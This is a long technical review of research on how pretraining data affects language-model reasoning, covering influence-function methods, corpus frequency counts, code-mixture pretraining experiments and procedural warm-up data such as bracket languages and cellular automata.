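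Another problem is that Li and colleagues' tests assume the most influential examples are of the same kind as the query, which is what influence scores are supposed to test. They did fine-tune new models on the examples each method selected. The examples selected by representation similarity gave better results for emotions and sentence transformations, but all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic.

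Later results are mixed. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, used several methods to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations with a 1-billion-parameter model. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.007, LESS scored 0.659, gradient similarity 0.631, representation similarity 0.404 and DataInf 0.152. Representation similarity is not always better than gradient methods, and not all of them do as poorly as DataInf. But the two best methods don't use an inverse Hessian, so we can infer little about EK-FAC from this comparison. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC either.

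*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* comes closest to a reply. It attributes much of the poor performance of influence functions to calculating the curvature term inaccurately. To test this, the researchers predicted, for each task, how models trained on 100 random halves of the data would behave on test items, then trained those models and compared the predicted and actual rankings. Their more accurate method, ASTRA, reached a rank correlation of about 0.5 in many settings, and about 0.6 when they averaged scores from several training runs. For one image classifier, averaged scores gave a correlation of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC.

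This is good evidence that influence functions can predict the effects of changing data. It also shows how much error remains, even for models small enough to check directly. GPT-2 was the only language model tested, again with fine-tuning data.

### Approximations that could favour layout

Ruis and colleagues compared their code with a public implementation on GPT-2. The scores had a correlation of 0.993, and on average about 47 of the top 50 documents were the same. This makes a programming error unlikely, but both versions use EK-FAC, so the comparison cannot reveal errors in the method itself. Several of its simplifications could make layout look more important than it is, or hide the contribution of a procedure:

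- The scores leave out the attention layers. If those layers handle the numbers, the feed-forward layers may contribute mostly to the wording around them.
- The scores also leave out the fine-tuning data. If the model learned to write numbered steps from Cohere's demonstrations, the study could only look for the source of that habit among pretraining documents.
- All the gradients come from the end of a training stage, when a document that taught subtraction early on may have almost no gradient left, but one with an unusual layout may still have a large one.
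- EK-FAC's independence assumptions may fit badly if a method involves several layers working together.
- If the numbers in a completion contribute only a small part of its gradient, compressing the query gradients could discard some of that part. The researchers' check on this shortcut used ordinary text, not arithmetic.

The direction of these effects is partly guesswork. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that influence scores may tolerate some errors in the curvature and be very sensitive to others. Scoring the slope queries with a method that makes different approximations would be a useful check. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) proposes one candidate, which avoids inverting the Hessian by considering a distribution of parameter values near the trained model. The paper reports results as good as those of the best existing influence functions,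 with less computation for large models. If the same documents ranked high under both methods, errors specific to EK-FAC would be a less likely explanation for their ranking.

### Why the two model sizes disagree

The 7B and 35B models' influence scores on shared prompts barely correlate (0.02), which raises a further doubt about the method. Only the query about Belgium's capital has a correlation above 0.11, at 0.19. Both models wrote the same completion for it, which fits the idea that wording affects the scores, but 0.19 is still low for identical text.

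Ruis and colleagues explain the low correlation between the models' scores by proposing that the larger model relies on different data, which they connect with the trend towards abstraction that Grosse and colleagues found. The scores could also be too noisy to correlate. If the models relied on exactly the same documents and their scores were equally noisy, a correlation of 0.02 would mean that about 98% of the variation in each set of scores was noise.

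The high correlations within each model do not rule this out. Two completions with nearly the same gradient will get nearly the same scores for every document, even if those scores are inaccurate, because both calculations use the same document gradients and curvature. Scores from different models are not guaranteed to agree in this way, so comparing them is a more demanding test of whether the scores depend on the documents rather than on the peculiarities of one trained network.

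Some evidence suggests that model size alone should not make so much difference between the two Command R models, which differ in size by only a factor of five. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Datasets that gave the largest model a lower loss on a test generally did the same for models trained with as little as 1/175 of the compute. For the smallest models, trained with 1/370 of the compute, the match was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

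That experiment compares whole datasets, so individual documents could still matter differently. Khaddaj and colleagues studied single training examples, but only in image classifiers. They found that the most helpful and the most harmful images were largely the same across model sizes. Influence scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller also predicted the largest ImageNet model's behaviour almost as well as its own scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Both correlations are low, so neither set of scores explained most of the model's behaviour.

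Other studies show that influence scores can be unstable. *f-INE* (2025) compares scores for the same examples across three training runs that differ only in random seed. It introduces a method whose scores, relative to their average size, vary 64% less than those of LESS. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* ranks fine-tuning examples by their influence on sets of correctly answered questions. Rankings based on 10 and 100 questions had a correlation of 0.52 for maths and 0.51 for code. A ranking based on a single question, as in the 2024 study, would probably be even less stable.

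Noise is therefore at least as plausible as a difference in strategy, and both may contribute. Training a second 7B model on the same data with a different random seed would help to separate them. If the two 7B models' scores also correlated at only about 0.02, the low correlation between the 7B and 35B models would not show that larger models learn from different documents. A much higher correlation would support the explanation that Ruis and colleagues prefer. The experiment would also show whether the documents that rank high for slope questions do so in more than one training run, which the present results establish for only a handful.

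## Evidence from counting words and phrases in the training corpus

Influence scores are estimates, and for large models researchers could calculate them only for a sample of documents. Counting is simpler and can cover the whole corpus. Researchers count how often the numbers, names or phrases in a test item occur in the pretraining data, then check whether the counts predict the model's accuracy or the probability it gives the answer. Accuracy should rise with the counts if the model retrieves answers but, at first sight, should not depend on them if the model has learned a method.

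Counting words and phrases requires a public, searchable corpus. The leading companies keep theirs private, so most of the evidence comes from small or old open models.

### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, applied the idea to arithmetic. They tested three models with 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text. A typical question was "What is 23 times 18?" The model usually saw a few solved examples first, and it had to answer without writing any steps. The first number had at most two digits and the second was between 1 and 50, which gave 5,000 questions for each operation.

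The researchers ranked the first numbers by how often they occur in the Pile and subtracted the accuracy on the rarest tenth from the accuracy on the most common tenth. They repeated the calculation using how often the first number occurs within five words of the second number, or of the answer. The results below are for the largest model, GPT-J-6B, with two solved examples in the prompt.

| Operation | Overall accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
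|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J answered at least 77.6% of the multiplication questions correctly for the most common numbers and at most 22.4% for the rarest. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between the neighbouring numbers 23 and 24, and was higher for 24, the more common of the two.

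The gap disappeared on one easy task, converting decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-J got every one of these conversions right. It converted years into months correctly 57% of the time, and its accuracy was 59 percentage points higher on common combinations of number and unit than on rare ones.

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason should not do much worse with less common terms. But they make no causal claim, and difficulty is an obvious confounder. The most common numbers below 100 probably include most of the single digits, and multiplying by 3 is easier than multiplying by 87 whatever the corpus contains. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) raises a related problem, since larger numbers are likely to be rarer in training data and also take up more tokens. Comparing 23 with 24 avoids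 most of this. However, even the rarest numbers in the test occur millions of times in the Pile, so they are rare only relative to the others.

### Later models

The effect looked much weaker in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. *Tokenization counts* (2024) examines the model's errors in adding numbers of seven to nine digits. OpenAI has not released the training data, so the researchers estimated each token's frequency from its position in the tokenizer's vocabulary, which lists common tokens first. If frequency caused the errors, the wrong tokens should usually be more common than the correct ones. They were in 56% of the 425 errors, compared with 50% expected by chance. Adding commas so that the model grouped digits from the right cut the errors to 25, so grouping mattered far more than frequency. The frequency estimate is rough, though, and the test concerns the tokens in the answer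 rather than the numbers in the question.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, used actual counts and a stronger open model, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which solved 82% of the primary-school problems in GSM8K. For each token in the model's reasoning traces, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates and measured how closely the candidates' probabilities followed their frequency after the same preceding words in the corpus. They used two other scores to measure how often the candidates occur together with important words in the question or earlier in the answer.

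The researchers report that memorized local phrases lead to as many as 67% of wrong tokens, but this overstates the result because they attributed each wrong token to whichever of the three scores was highest. The three shares therefore add up to 100% even if all the scores are low. Better evidence comes from faulty steps on GSM8K, where the highest-scoring token was wrong 46% of the time, compared with 16% for a token chosen at random. Frequent phrases therefore seem to be involved in some errors. They can also help, because correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on the original GSM8K problems, though the reverse was true on versions with unusual numbers.

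The counts may also come from the wrong corpus. The researchers searched Dolma 1.7, but *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives OLMo-mix-1124 as the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2.

### Pairing phrases from questions and answers

Counting single terms works for sums but not for most other questions. For example, many recipes contain the word "tapioca" but would not help a model name the food made from a particular tropical root. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts pairs of related phrases. The paper's final version appeared in 2025, and some later work cites it under Antoniades's name.

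The researchers first build a task-gram table. They take every n-word phrase in a question and in its correct answer, and convert each phrase into a vector that represents its meaning. They pair a phrase from the question with one from the answer if the two vectors are similar enough and the phrases occur together in at least one document in the corpus. For trivia questions, the whole answer counts as one phrase. The question about the tropical root gives pairs such as "fleshy root contains" and "tapioca", while an English sentence and its Spanish translation give "new law" and "nueva ley".

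The table then becomes a simple language model, the task-gram language model. For an input phrase a and an output phrase b, it gives the probability

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

where C(a) is the number of times a occurs in the corpus and C(a, b) is the number of times a and b occur in the same document. The phrases can be far apart, which matters because a page may describe the root in its first paragraph and name the food in its last.

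For each pair, the researchers also calculate the probability that the large language model gives to b at its place in the correct answer, given the whole question. Distributional memorization is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of probabilities across all test pairs. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it is 1 if both models rank the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

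Suppose a test has four questions with one pair each. The numbers here are invented.

| Pair | Input phrase occurs | Together with the answer | Task-gram probability | Large model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital city Australia → Canberra | 4,000 | 2,400 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| largest living bird → ostrich | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| fleshy root contains → tapioca | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
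| first time ever → Roberta Flack | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.4 |

The rankings differ only in the order of the last two pairs. With rank differences of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. The rankings disagree because the phrase "first time ever", part of the title of a Roberta Flack song, occurs in so many other contexts that its task-gram probability is tiny. The measure therefore depends on how distinctive a question's wording is as well as on how often the corpus states the fact.

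### Facts, translation and reasoning

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. They used TriviaQA for facts, WMT for translation from and into European languages, MMLU for exam questions, and GSM8K for maths. They divided the MMLU subjects by whether they mainly need knowledge or reasoning, though the reasoning group includes law and biology.

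| Task | Distributional memorization | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 with three-word phrases | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Above 0.25 with three-word phrases | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Lower with three-word phrases, similar with five-word phrases | Falls |
| WMT | Not significant | Larger models write more phrase pairs that are not in the Pile |
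| GSM8K | Not significant | The two rankings disagree more |

The clearest result, a Spearman correlation of 0.35 for TriviaQA, is modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation in the ranks.

The researchers conclude that models rely more on memorization for simple knowledge questions and more on generalization for harder reasoning questions. The claim about generalization doesn't follow from their results, because they define distributional generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so any lack of correlation with the corpus counts as generalization. A model that assigned probabilities at random would meet this definition without having learned a method.

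This matters most for GSM8K, where the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. With so few correct answers, the researchers had to judge the models by how closely their working resembled the reference solutions. The lack of correlation could reflect the models' inability to do the task. The researchers also found no significant correlation for OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In a separate test with two different prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model solved only about 3% of the problems.

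The translation result is more informative because the larger models could translate. Their translations were better for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, but the probabilities they gave to particular phrases did not follow the counts. The researchers suggest that the models transfer translation skills between languages, which would be a kind of generalization. The result shows that accuracy can depend on the amount of relevant text without depending on particular phrases in it, but it provides little evidence about arithmetic.

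They also tried to use the distinction to improve prompts. GPT-4o rewrote each task's instructions to use either more common or less common phrases. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on TriviaQA was 28.7% with common phrases and 23.2% with rare ones. On GSM8K, every model did slightly better with rare phrases, but by at most 1.6 points (7.9% versus 6.3%). Each corpus and task had only one prompt of each kind, so other differences in wording could easily explain a gap of that size.

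### The correlation during training

Language models seem to learn the simplest statistics of their corpus first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a small model's predictions at first followed the frequencies of single words, then those of two-word sequences, then those of longer sequences, up to at least five words.

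*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked a version of distributional memorization through the training of Pythia models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. Instead of task-grams, it used an ∞-gram model, which predicts each token from the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the corpus. On TriviaQA, about 89% of these runs were five tokens or shorter, so the measure mainly captures short, local phrases.

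The researchers compared the correlation with the ∞-gram model to the effective rank of the language models' internal representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions the representations use. The effective rank is 100 if the variation is spread equally over 100 directions, and much lower if a few of them dominate. It collapsed briefly at the start of training, rose for a long period, and later fell. The correlation increased while the effective rank was rising, peaked near the end of the rise, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came after the correlation peaked.

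The researchers interpret the later period as one in which the models learn to use longer contexts, though they acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. A model can answer most trivia questions only by recalling facts, so its recall must still have been improving after the correlation stopped rising. A flat or falling correlation with short phrases is therefore poor evidence that a model has moved from recall to using a method.

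The same caution applies to comparisons between model sizes. Wang and colleagues found that the ∞-gram correlation was always lower in larger models, even on TriviaQA, where the task-gram correlation increased. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a similar decline for five-word sequences, from 0.57 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 in one with 2.8 billion. Larger models depend less on the last few words, but they may still be recalling material from longer passages in the training data.

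### Why a learned method can depend on frequency

A model can follow a method and still do better with common text, as tests with simple ciphers show. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and the same steps decode it whether or not the message is a likely sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

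McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the test with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. Its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The model is unlikely to have read the improbable messages before, so it must have decoded many of them by some method, which worked less often when the result was unusual. McCoy and colleagues measured the probability of the text, which is closely related to phrase counts in a corpus, rather than the counts themselves.

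Suppose a model's method favours the right token over a wrong one by 60 to 40, but the wrong token is three times as common in similar contexts. If the model multiplies the two sources of evidence, the odds become 60 to 120 and it chooses the wrong token. If the method instead favours the right token by 99 to 1, the odds become 99 to 3 and the model chooses correctly. A more reliable method would therefore shrink the frequency effect without removing its cause. This fits o1-preview's results on common and rare versions of the same task. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer second-letter version.

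Frequency can also affect a model's answer when the model neither applies a method nor recalls the answer. To study questions about which of two countries is larger, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on ordinary text plus a small proportion of sentences stating the correct comparison. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the models first tended to choose the country they had seen more often, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the larger one. The first strategy is a useful shortcut because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often.

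This study provides causal evidence because the researchers also changed the frequencies. When they selected text that mentioned the countries about equally often, the models relied less on frequency and learned the correct comparison sooner. The selected text also covered different topics, which may have contributed. With the natural frequencies, the models still did better when the correct country was the more common one, even after they had learned to compare sizes. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model went through the same stages without any added sentences, though nobody changed its data to test the cause.

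The gap that Razeghi and colleagues found could arise because GPT-J retrieved common products, applied a method that works badly with rare numbers, or guessed common answers. To separate retrieval from the other two, researchers would need to compare questions that are equally difficult and use equally common numbers, but whose complete equations appear in the corpus at different rates. If accuracy rose with the number of documents containing a complete equation, such as 23 × 18 = 414, that would favour retrieval. The gap is wider when the count includes the answer (89.9 points rather than 77.6), but this is weak evidence for retrieval because small answers are both common and easy.

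The opposite result would not show that the model used a method either. Counts cover only the wording that researchers search for, so they would miss many of the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found, as well as tables with the numbers in separate columns.

### Agreement with influence scores

Counting and influence scores agree best on facts. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to factual questions in the most influential documents, and phrase counts also correlate most strongly with probabilities on factual questions. The agreement is more persuasive because the methods have different weaknesses. Counts cannot show what a completion depends on, and influence scores can miss text that is rare or often repeated.

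In a small comparison, Wang and colleagues retrieved 100 documents for each test item, 50 containing a phrase pair and 50 containing only the output phrase. They scored the documents by gradient similarity at several points in training. Documents with the full pair had more influence on all three tasks, and for the largest model influence was highest on TriviaQA. However, the score adds up the contributions of all the pairs in a test item, so tasks with more pairs per item would tend to score higher for that reason alone. The comparison did not include GSM8K, so it does not cover mathematical reasoning.

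For arithmetic, the two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. GPT-J's accuracy depended heavily on the numbers in the question, but in the 2024 study the numbers hardly affected which documents were influential. The choice of tasks may be one reason. GPT-J answered directly and got most multiplication questions wrong, whereas Ruis and colleagues chose easy tasks with small numbers, which their models could usually solve step by step. The 2024 study therefore looked mainly at common numbers and successful calculations, where any effect of frequency would be smallest.

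The results could also reflect different parts of the same process. A model learns what 23 means from dates, prices, ages and page numbers in millions of documents. Each document would have a negligible influence on any one calculation and would not rank high in an influence study, but together they could determine how reliably the model handles the number. The model could still learn the method of calculation from the documents that do rank high.

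## Experiments that add code or algorithm-generated text to pretraining

Influence scores and phrase counts describe an already trained model, so some other property of the data may always explain the patterns they reveal. Training experiments remove much of that doubt. Researchers train a model from scratch on each of two corpora that differ in one respect, then compare the results. If everything else is equal, the difference in performance is the effect of the data, including anything the model learned early on that no longer shows up in its final gradients.

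Such experiments require a lot of computation, so the models are small. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, estimate that repeating their training runs, with models of only 374 million parameters, would take about 750 days on one TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At that size, each run of 200 billion tokens took 13,824 chip-hours, or 576 days on one chip. The smaller model in the 2024 study by Ruis and colleagues is two and a half times as large as the largest of these models.

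The experiments also can't show which documents matter, because they change the share of a whole kind of text. But they can show the total effect of code on reasoning, which the 2024 study did not determine because code was common among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents.

### Code instead of text, and code on top of it

Developers have been adding more code to the training data of general-purpose models. Meta raised the share of code from 4.5% for Llama 2 to 17% for Llama 3, according to Aryabumi and colleagues. Models trained on more code often reason better, but they usually differ in other ways too. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 with further training on code, so it was trained on more data overall as well as more code.

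Petty and colleagues separated these factors by mixing web text and GitHub code in two ways. In the competitive setting, they held the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced between 0% and 90% of the text with code. In the additive setting, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added code, so a mixture with a code share of m had 132/(1 − m) billion tokens in total, or 264 billion at 50% code. They also trained text-only models on each of these larger totals, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

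Using both settings helps separate the effect of adding code from the effect of removing text. If general knowledge declines when code replaces text, the model may simply have been trained on too little text. If it also declines when the amount of text stays the same, the code itself must be interfering. If a skill improves in the additive setting, comparing the result with the text-only model trained on the same total amount of data shows whether extra text would have helped as much.

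Code improved arithmetic in both settings, especially for numbers with more digits. In the competitive setting, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. But the questions were multiple-choice and the models showed no working, so a model could do well by learning roughly how large products are, without learning to multiply. For example, one question is 68,824 times 42,716, and the options include "banana" and "house". Rounding to 70,000 × 43,000, or about 3 billion, is enough to pick out the right answer, 2,939,885,984. The improvement also conflicts with the continued-training study by Razeghi and colleagues, in which code made simple arithmetic worse. The two studies introduced code at different stages and used different questions, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

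The researchers also fine-tuned the models to translate English sentences into logical notation, then tested them on unfamiliar combinations of familiar words and structures. On the harder cases in one version of the test, the fitted line rises by 14.7 percentage points in the competitive setting and 16.5 in the additive setting as the share of code goes from 0% to 100%. The models got better at putting the right words in the right places. The proportion of outputs with balanced parentheses hardly changed, so the gain doesn't come from code teaching the models to close parentheses.

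The benefit did not extend to outputs in ordinary English. Models trained on more code did worse at turning active sentences into passive ones. Code also lowered scores on questions about general knowledge, such as how many legs a horse has, and about what a speaker implies. These losses also occurred in the additive setting, so a shortage of text can't fully explain them.

Petty and colleagues conclude that adding code helps on balance, but their tests across all 204 BigBench tasks support a narrower claim. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, code significantly increased the spread of results (p = 0.0002) and raised the upper quartile (p = 0.006) without significantly changing the average.

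### Code before text

Aryabumi and colleagues also found a trade-off between reasoning and knowledge. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on mixtures of 0% to 100% code. The model trained on 25% code scored highest on reasoning, 3.4% above the text-only model in relative terms. With code alone, reasoning scores fell by 18.3%. World knowledge scores fell by 3.4% at 25% code, 31% at 75% and 86% at 100%.

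"Reasoning" here means the average score on 11 benchmarks that test skills such as answering questions, completing sentences and judging whether one statement follows from another. These skills are closer to the social reasoning that Matlin and colleagues studied than to calculating a slope.

The order of the data mattered more than the overall mixture. The researchers compared four recipes of 400 billion tokens each:

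| First 200 billion tokens | Second 200 billion tokens | Reasoning, relative to text only |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | – |
| Half code, half text | Half code, half text | +3.2% |
| Half code, half text | 90% text, 10% code | +8.2% |
| Code and markup | 90% text, 10% code | +8.8% |

The last model was trained on only 180 billion tokens of text, less than half as many as the text-only model, yet it did better on reasoning tests written in English. Something it learned from code must have made the later text more useful. Its world knowledge is less clear because the paper's two comparisons disagree. One implies that it did about 14% worse than the text-only model, the other that it did about as well. The recipe that began with half code and then switched to text did best on world knowledge, 4.1% above text only.

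At 2.8 billion parameters, the two recipes that moved from code to text again beat the one that used half code throughout, by 6% to 7%. All three recipes include code, so this comparison is better evidence about when to use code than about whether it helps at this size. VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks* reports that cost prevented the researchers from testing at very large scales, but that they expect the findings to hold there.

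In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution about such extrapolation. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. At 1 billion parameters, accuracy on commonsense questions and on tests of whether one sentence implies another was lower with 45% code than with 25%. But the share of web text also fell from 65% to 25%, and the share of reference material tripled, so the extra code may not have caused the drop.

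Their comparison of web sources shows that the effect of a data source can change a lot between two small model sizes. Using web pages filtered for educational content raised accuracy on the implication tests by 5.0 points in the smaller models and lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones. Some of this difference could be noise, since one of the four tests has only 56 questions. The same filter had a more consistent effect on science questions, raising accuracy by 2.1 and 2.5 points at the two sizes.

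### Which properties of code matter

A program contains a method, strict formatting, names and often English comments, any of which could be useful. Aryabumi and colleagues compared types of code by replacing part of an all-code corpus. Replacing 10% with synthetic Python problems that had formally verified solutions improved reasoning by 9% and programming by 45%. Replacing 15% with StackExchange threads, notebooks and similar material improved reasoning by 6.3% but made programming worse.

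These models had seen no ordinary text, so they may have benefited mainly from the English in the threads and problem statements. The result may therefore be unrelated to the prominence of StackExchange among influential documents in the 2024 study. In the recipe that starts with half code and then moves to text, the synthetic problems improved reasoning by only 2%.

Later researchers examined the properties of code more closely, but they used fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining. Their models had already been trained on a lot of code, so the new examples may have brought out existing abilities rather than adding new ones.

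Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, ran 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. They started from 120,000 programming questions with answers in ten languages and altered the answers. Changing the structure of the code generally hurt performance more than changing its names, keywords or comments, particularly in maths and programming. Code with absurd or misleading comments remained useful.

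Their structural category is broad, however. It includes pseudocode and flowcharts, which often worked as well as real code, so other changes in the category must have caused most of the damage. One of these rewrote each program as numbered steps in plain English. The steps describe the same algorithm in the same order, yet models trained on them generally did worst. If code helped only by conveying a method, these models should have done about as well as those trained on pseudocode, so the notation itself also seems to help.

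In *Not All Code Is Equal*, Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the complexity of code, measured partly by the number of independent paths through a program. The JavaScript function for finding a line in the 2024 study has two paths, one for vertical lines and one for all others. Twist and colleagues sorted programs into five levels, fine-tuned six models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on 8,087 examples from each level, and did the same with a mixture of all levels. Scores on reasoning tests usually peaked at intermediate complexity.

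They also report that training on a single level beat the mixture in 83% of experiments, but this figure appears to count every experiment in which at least one of the five levels beat the mixture. If complexity made no difference, each of the six datasets would be equally likely to perform best, and one of the five levels would do so five times in six, which is also 83%. The peak at intermediate complexity is therefore better evidence than the 83% figure.

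### Brackets, lists and other text without facts

Code always mixes structure with content. Simple algorithms or formal grammars can instead generate procedural data, which has structure but no facts about the world. A standard example is the Dyck language, which consists of correctly nested brackets. The sequence `([{}])` belongs to it, but `([)]` does not, because the round bracket closes while the square one is still open.

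Suppose a model is given `([{}` and has to predict the next token. It could open another bracket, but it can only close the square bracket, which is the most recent one still open. The model has to look past the completed pair of curly brackets to find the opening square bracket. In a longer sequence, the matching bracket may be dozens of tokens back.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on several kinds of procedural data before teaching them other tasks. The data included brackets, list operations such as sorting or removing repeated items (1 2 2 becomes 1 2), and a cellular automaton, which updates a row of zeros and ones by a fixed rule.

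The largest gain was on a recall test, in which the model reads 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then sees one marker again and has to produce its value. Accuracy rose from about 10% without the warm-up to 98% after a warm-up on Dyck sequences. The researchers describe this as a test of long-context recall, but the input is only about 60 tokens long and the model has two layers, so the result does not show how well a large model would find a fact in a book.

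Several controls suggest that the gains came from the structure of the sequences. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within the most useful warm-up sequences, performance fell back to the baseline. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their overall size, also removed much of the benefit, as did adding noise to the weights. Directly encouraging the model to focus its attention on fewer tokens did not reproduce the gains.

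To test whether the warm-up also helped with ordinary training data, they then trained models of roughly 124 million parameters on a few million tokens of list operations, followed by web text, code with comments, or maths problems. As few as 2.1 million procedural tokens, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the main corpus, were enough to beat standard training. They also measured how much of the main corpus the warmed-up models needed to match the loss of a model trained on all of it without a warm-up.

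| Main corpus | Full size | Procedural tokens | Share of the main corpus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% |
| CodeParrot (code) | 1 billion tokens | 2.1 million | 67% |
| DeepMind-Math (maths problems) | 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million | 86% |

For web text, each procedural token replaced about 140 ordinary ones. The saving was smallest for maths, although Jiang and colleagues had expected maths and code to benefit substantially because they are so regular. More procedural data did not always help.

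The benefits persisted in models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, trained on up to 10.5 billion tokens. The largest model was trained on at most about eight tokens per parameter, well short of the 20 or so that researchers often use as a guide to efficient training, and a head start matters most when training is this short.

### Attention layers and MLP layers

After a warm-up, researchers can keep the weights of some layers and reset the others to random values. If the benefit survives, the useful structure must be in the layers they kept. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier, shorter study by the same group, used this method. The researchers warmed up a model by having it copy its input, then tested its recall. Keeping all the weights gave an accuracy of 18.8%, but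 keeping only the attention layers gave 99.0%. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers had evidently learned something specific to copying that interfered with recall.

They also combined layers from two models, one that had learned to remove repeated items from lists and one that had learned to predict the cellular automaton.

| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
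|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| List model, attention layers only | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Automaton model, all layers | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Attention from the list model, MLPs from the automaton model | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

In reversed addition, the digits run from right to left, so the model can carry as it writes. The combined model beats random weights on all four tasks, while each of the others does worse than random weights on at least one. The result comes from only one pairing in a tiny network, and some scores varied widely between runs (the 88.9% has a standard deviation of 27 points), but it suggests that different layers can learn separate, reusable operations.

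For ordinary training data, Jiang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the attention layers for Java code without comments, but from the MLP layers for web text and Wikipedia. With only the MLP layers from the warm-up, the model needed 42% of the web text rather than 55%. The researchers found this intriguing because many believe that MLP layers store facts, and procedural data contains none. Keeping both kinds of layer worked best for corpora that mix English with code or maths.

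Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, found instead that resetting the attention layers of a 1.6-billion-parameter model hurt performance most on both code and web text. On web text, the model did better without the MLP weights from the warm-up. They used different procedural data and models, and either difference could explain the disagreement about English.

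For code, the two groups agree that the attention layers matter, and these are the layers that the 2024 influence scores left out.

### Longer training and richer structure

Lee and colleagues tested the idea with larger models and much more text than Jiang and colleagues used. Their warm-up data came from a 12 × 12 grid in which each cell has one of ten states. At each step, a small random network updates every cell based on its own state and those of its neighbours. Each sequence uses a new network, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

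A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 164 million tokens of this data and then on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. Its final perplexity was about 6% lower than that of a model without the warm-up, and it reached that model's final perplexity after roughly 61 billion tokens. The speed advantage grew as training continued. In a separate comparison, warming up on the 164 million tokens led to 5% lower perplexity than warming up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

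The improvement in reasoning was smaller. Lee and colleagues gave 1.6-billion-parameter models 32 attempts at each word problem in GSM8K. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, which is statistically significant but of little practical importance. The gain on a collection of varied reasoning tasks was larger, from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts. The improvement in programming was not significant.

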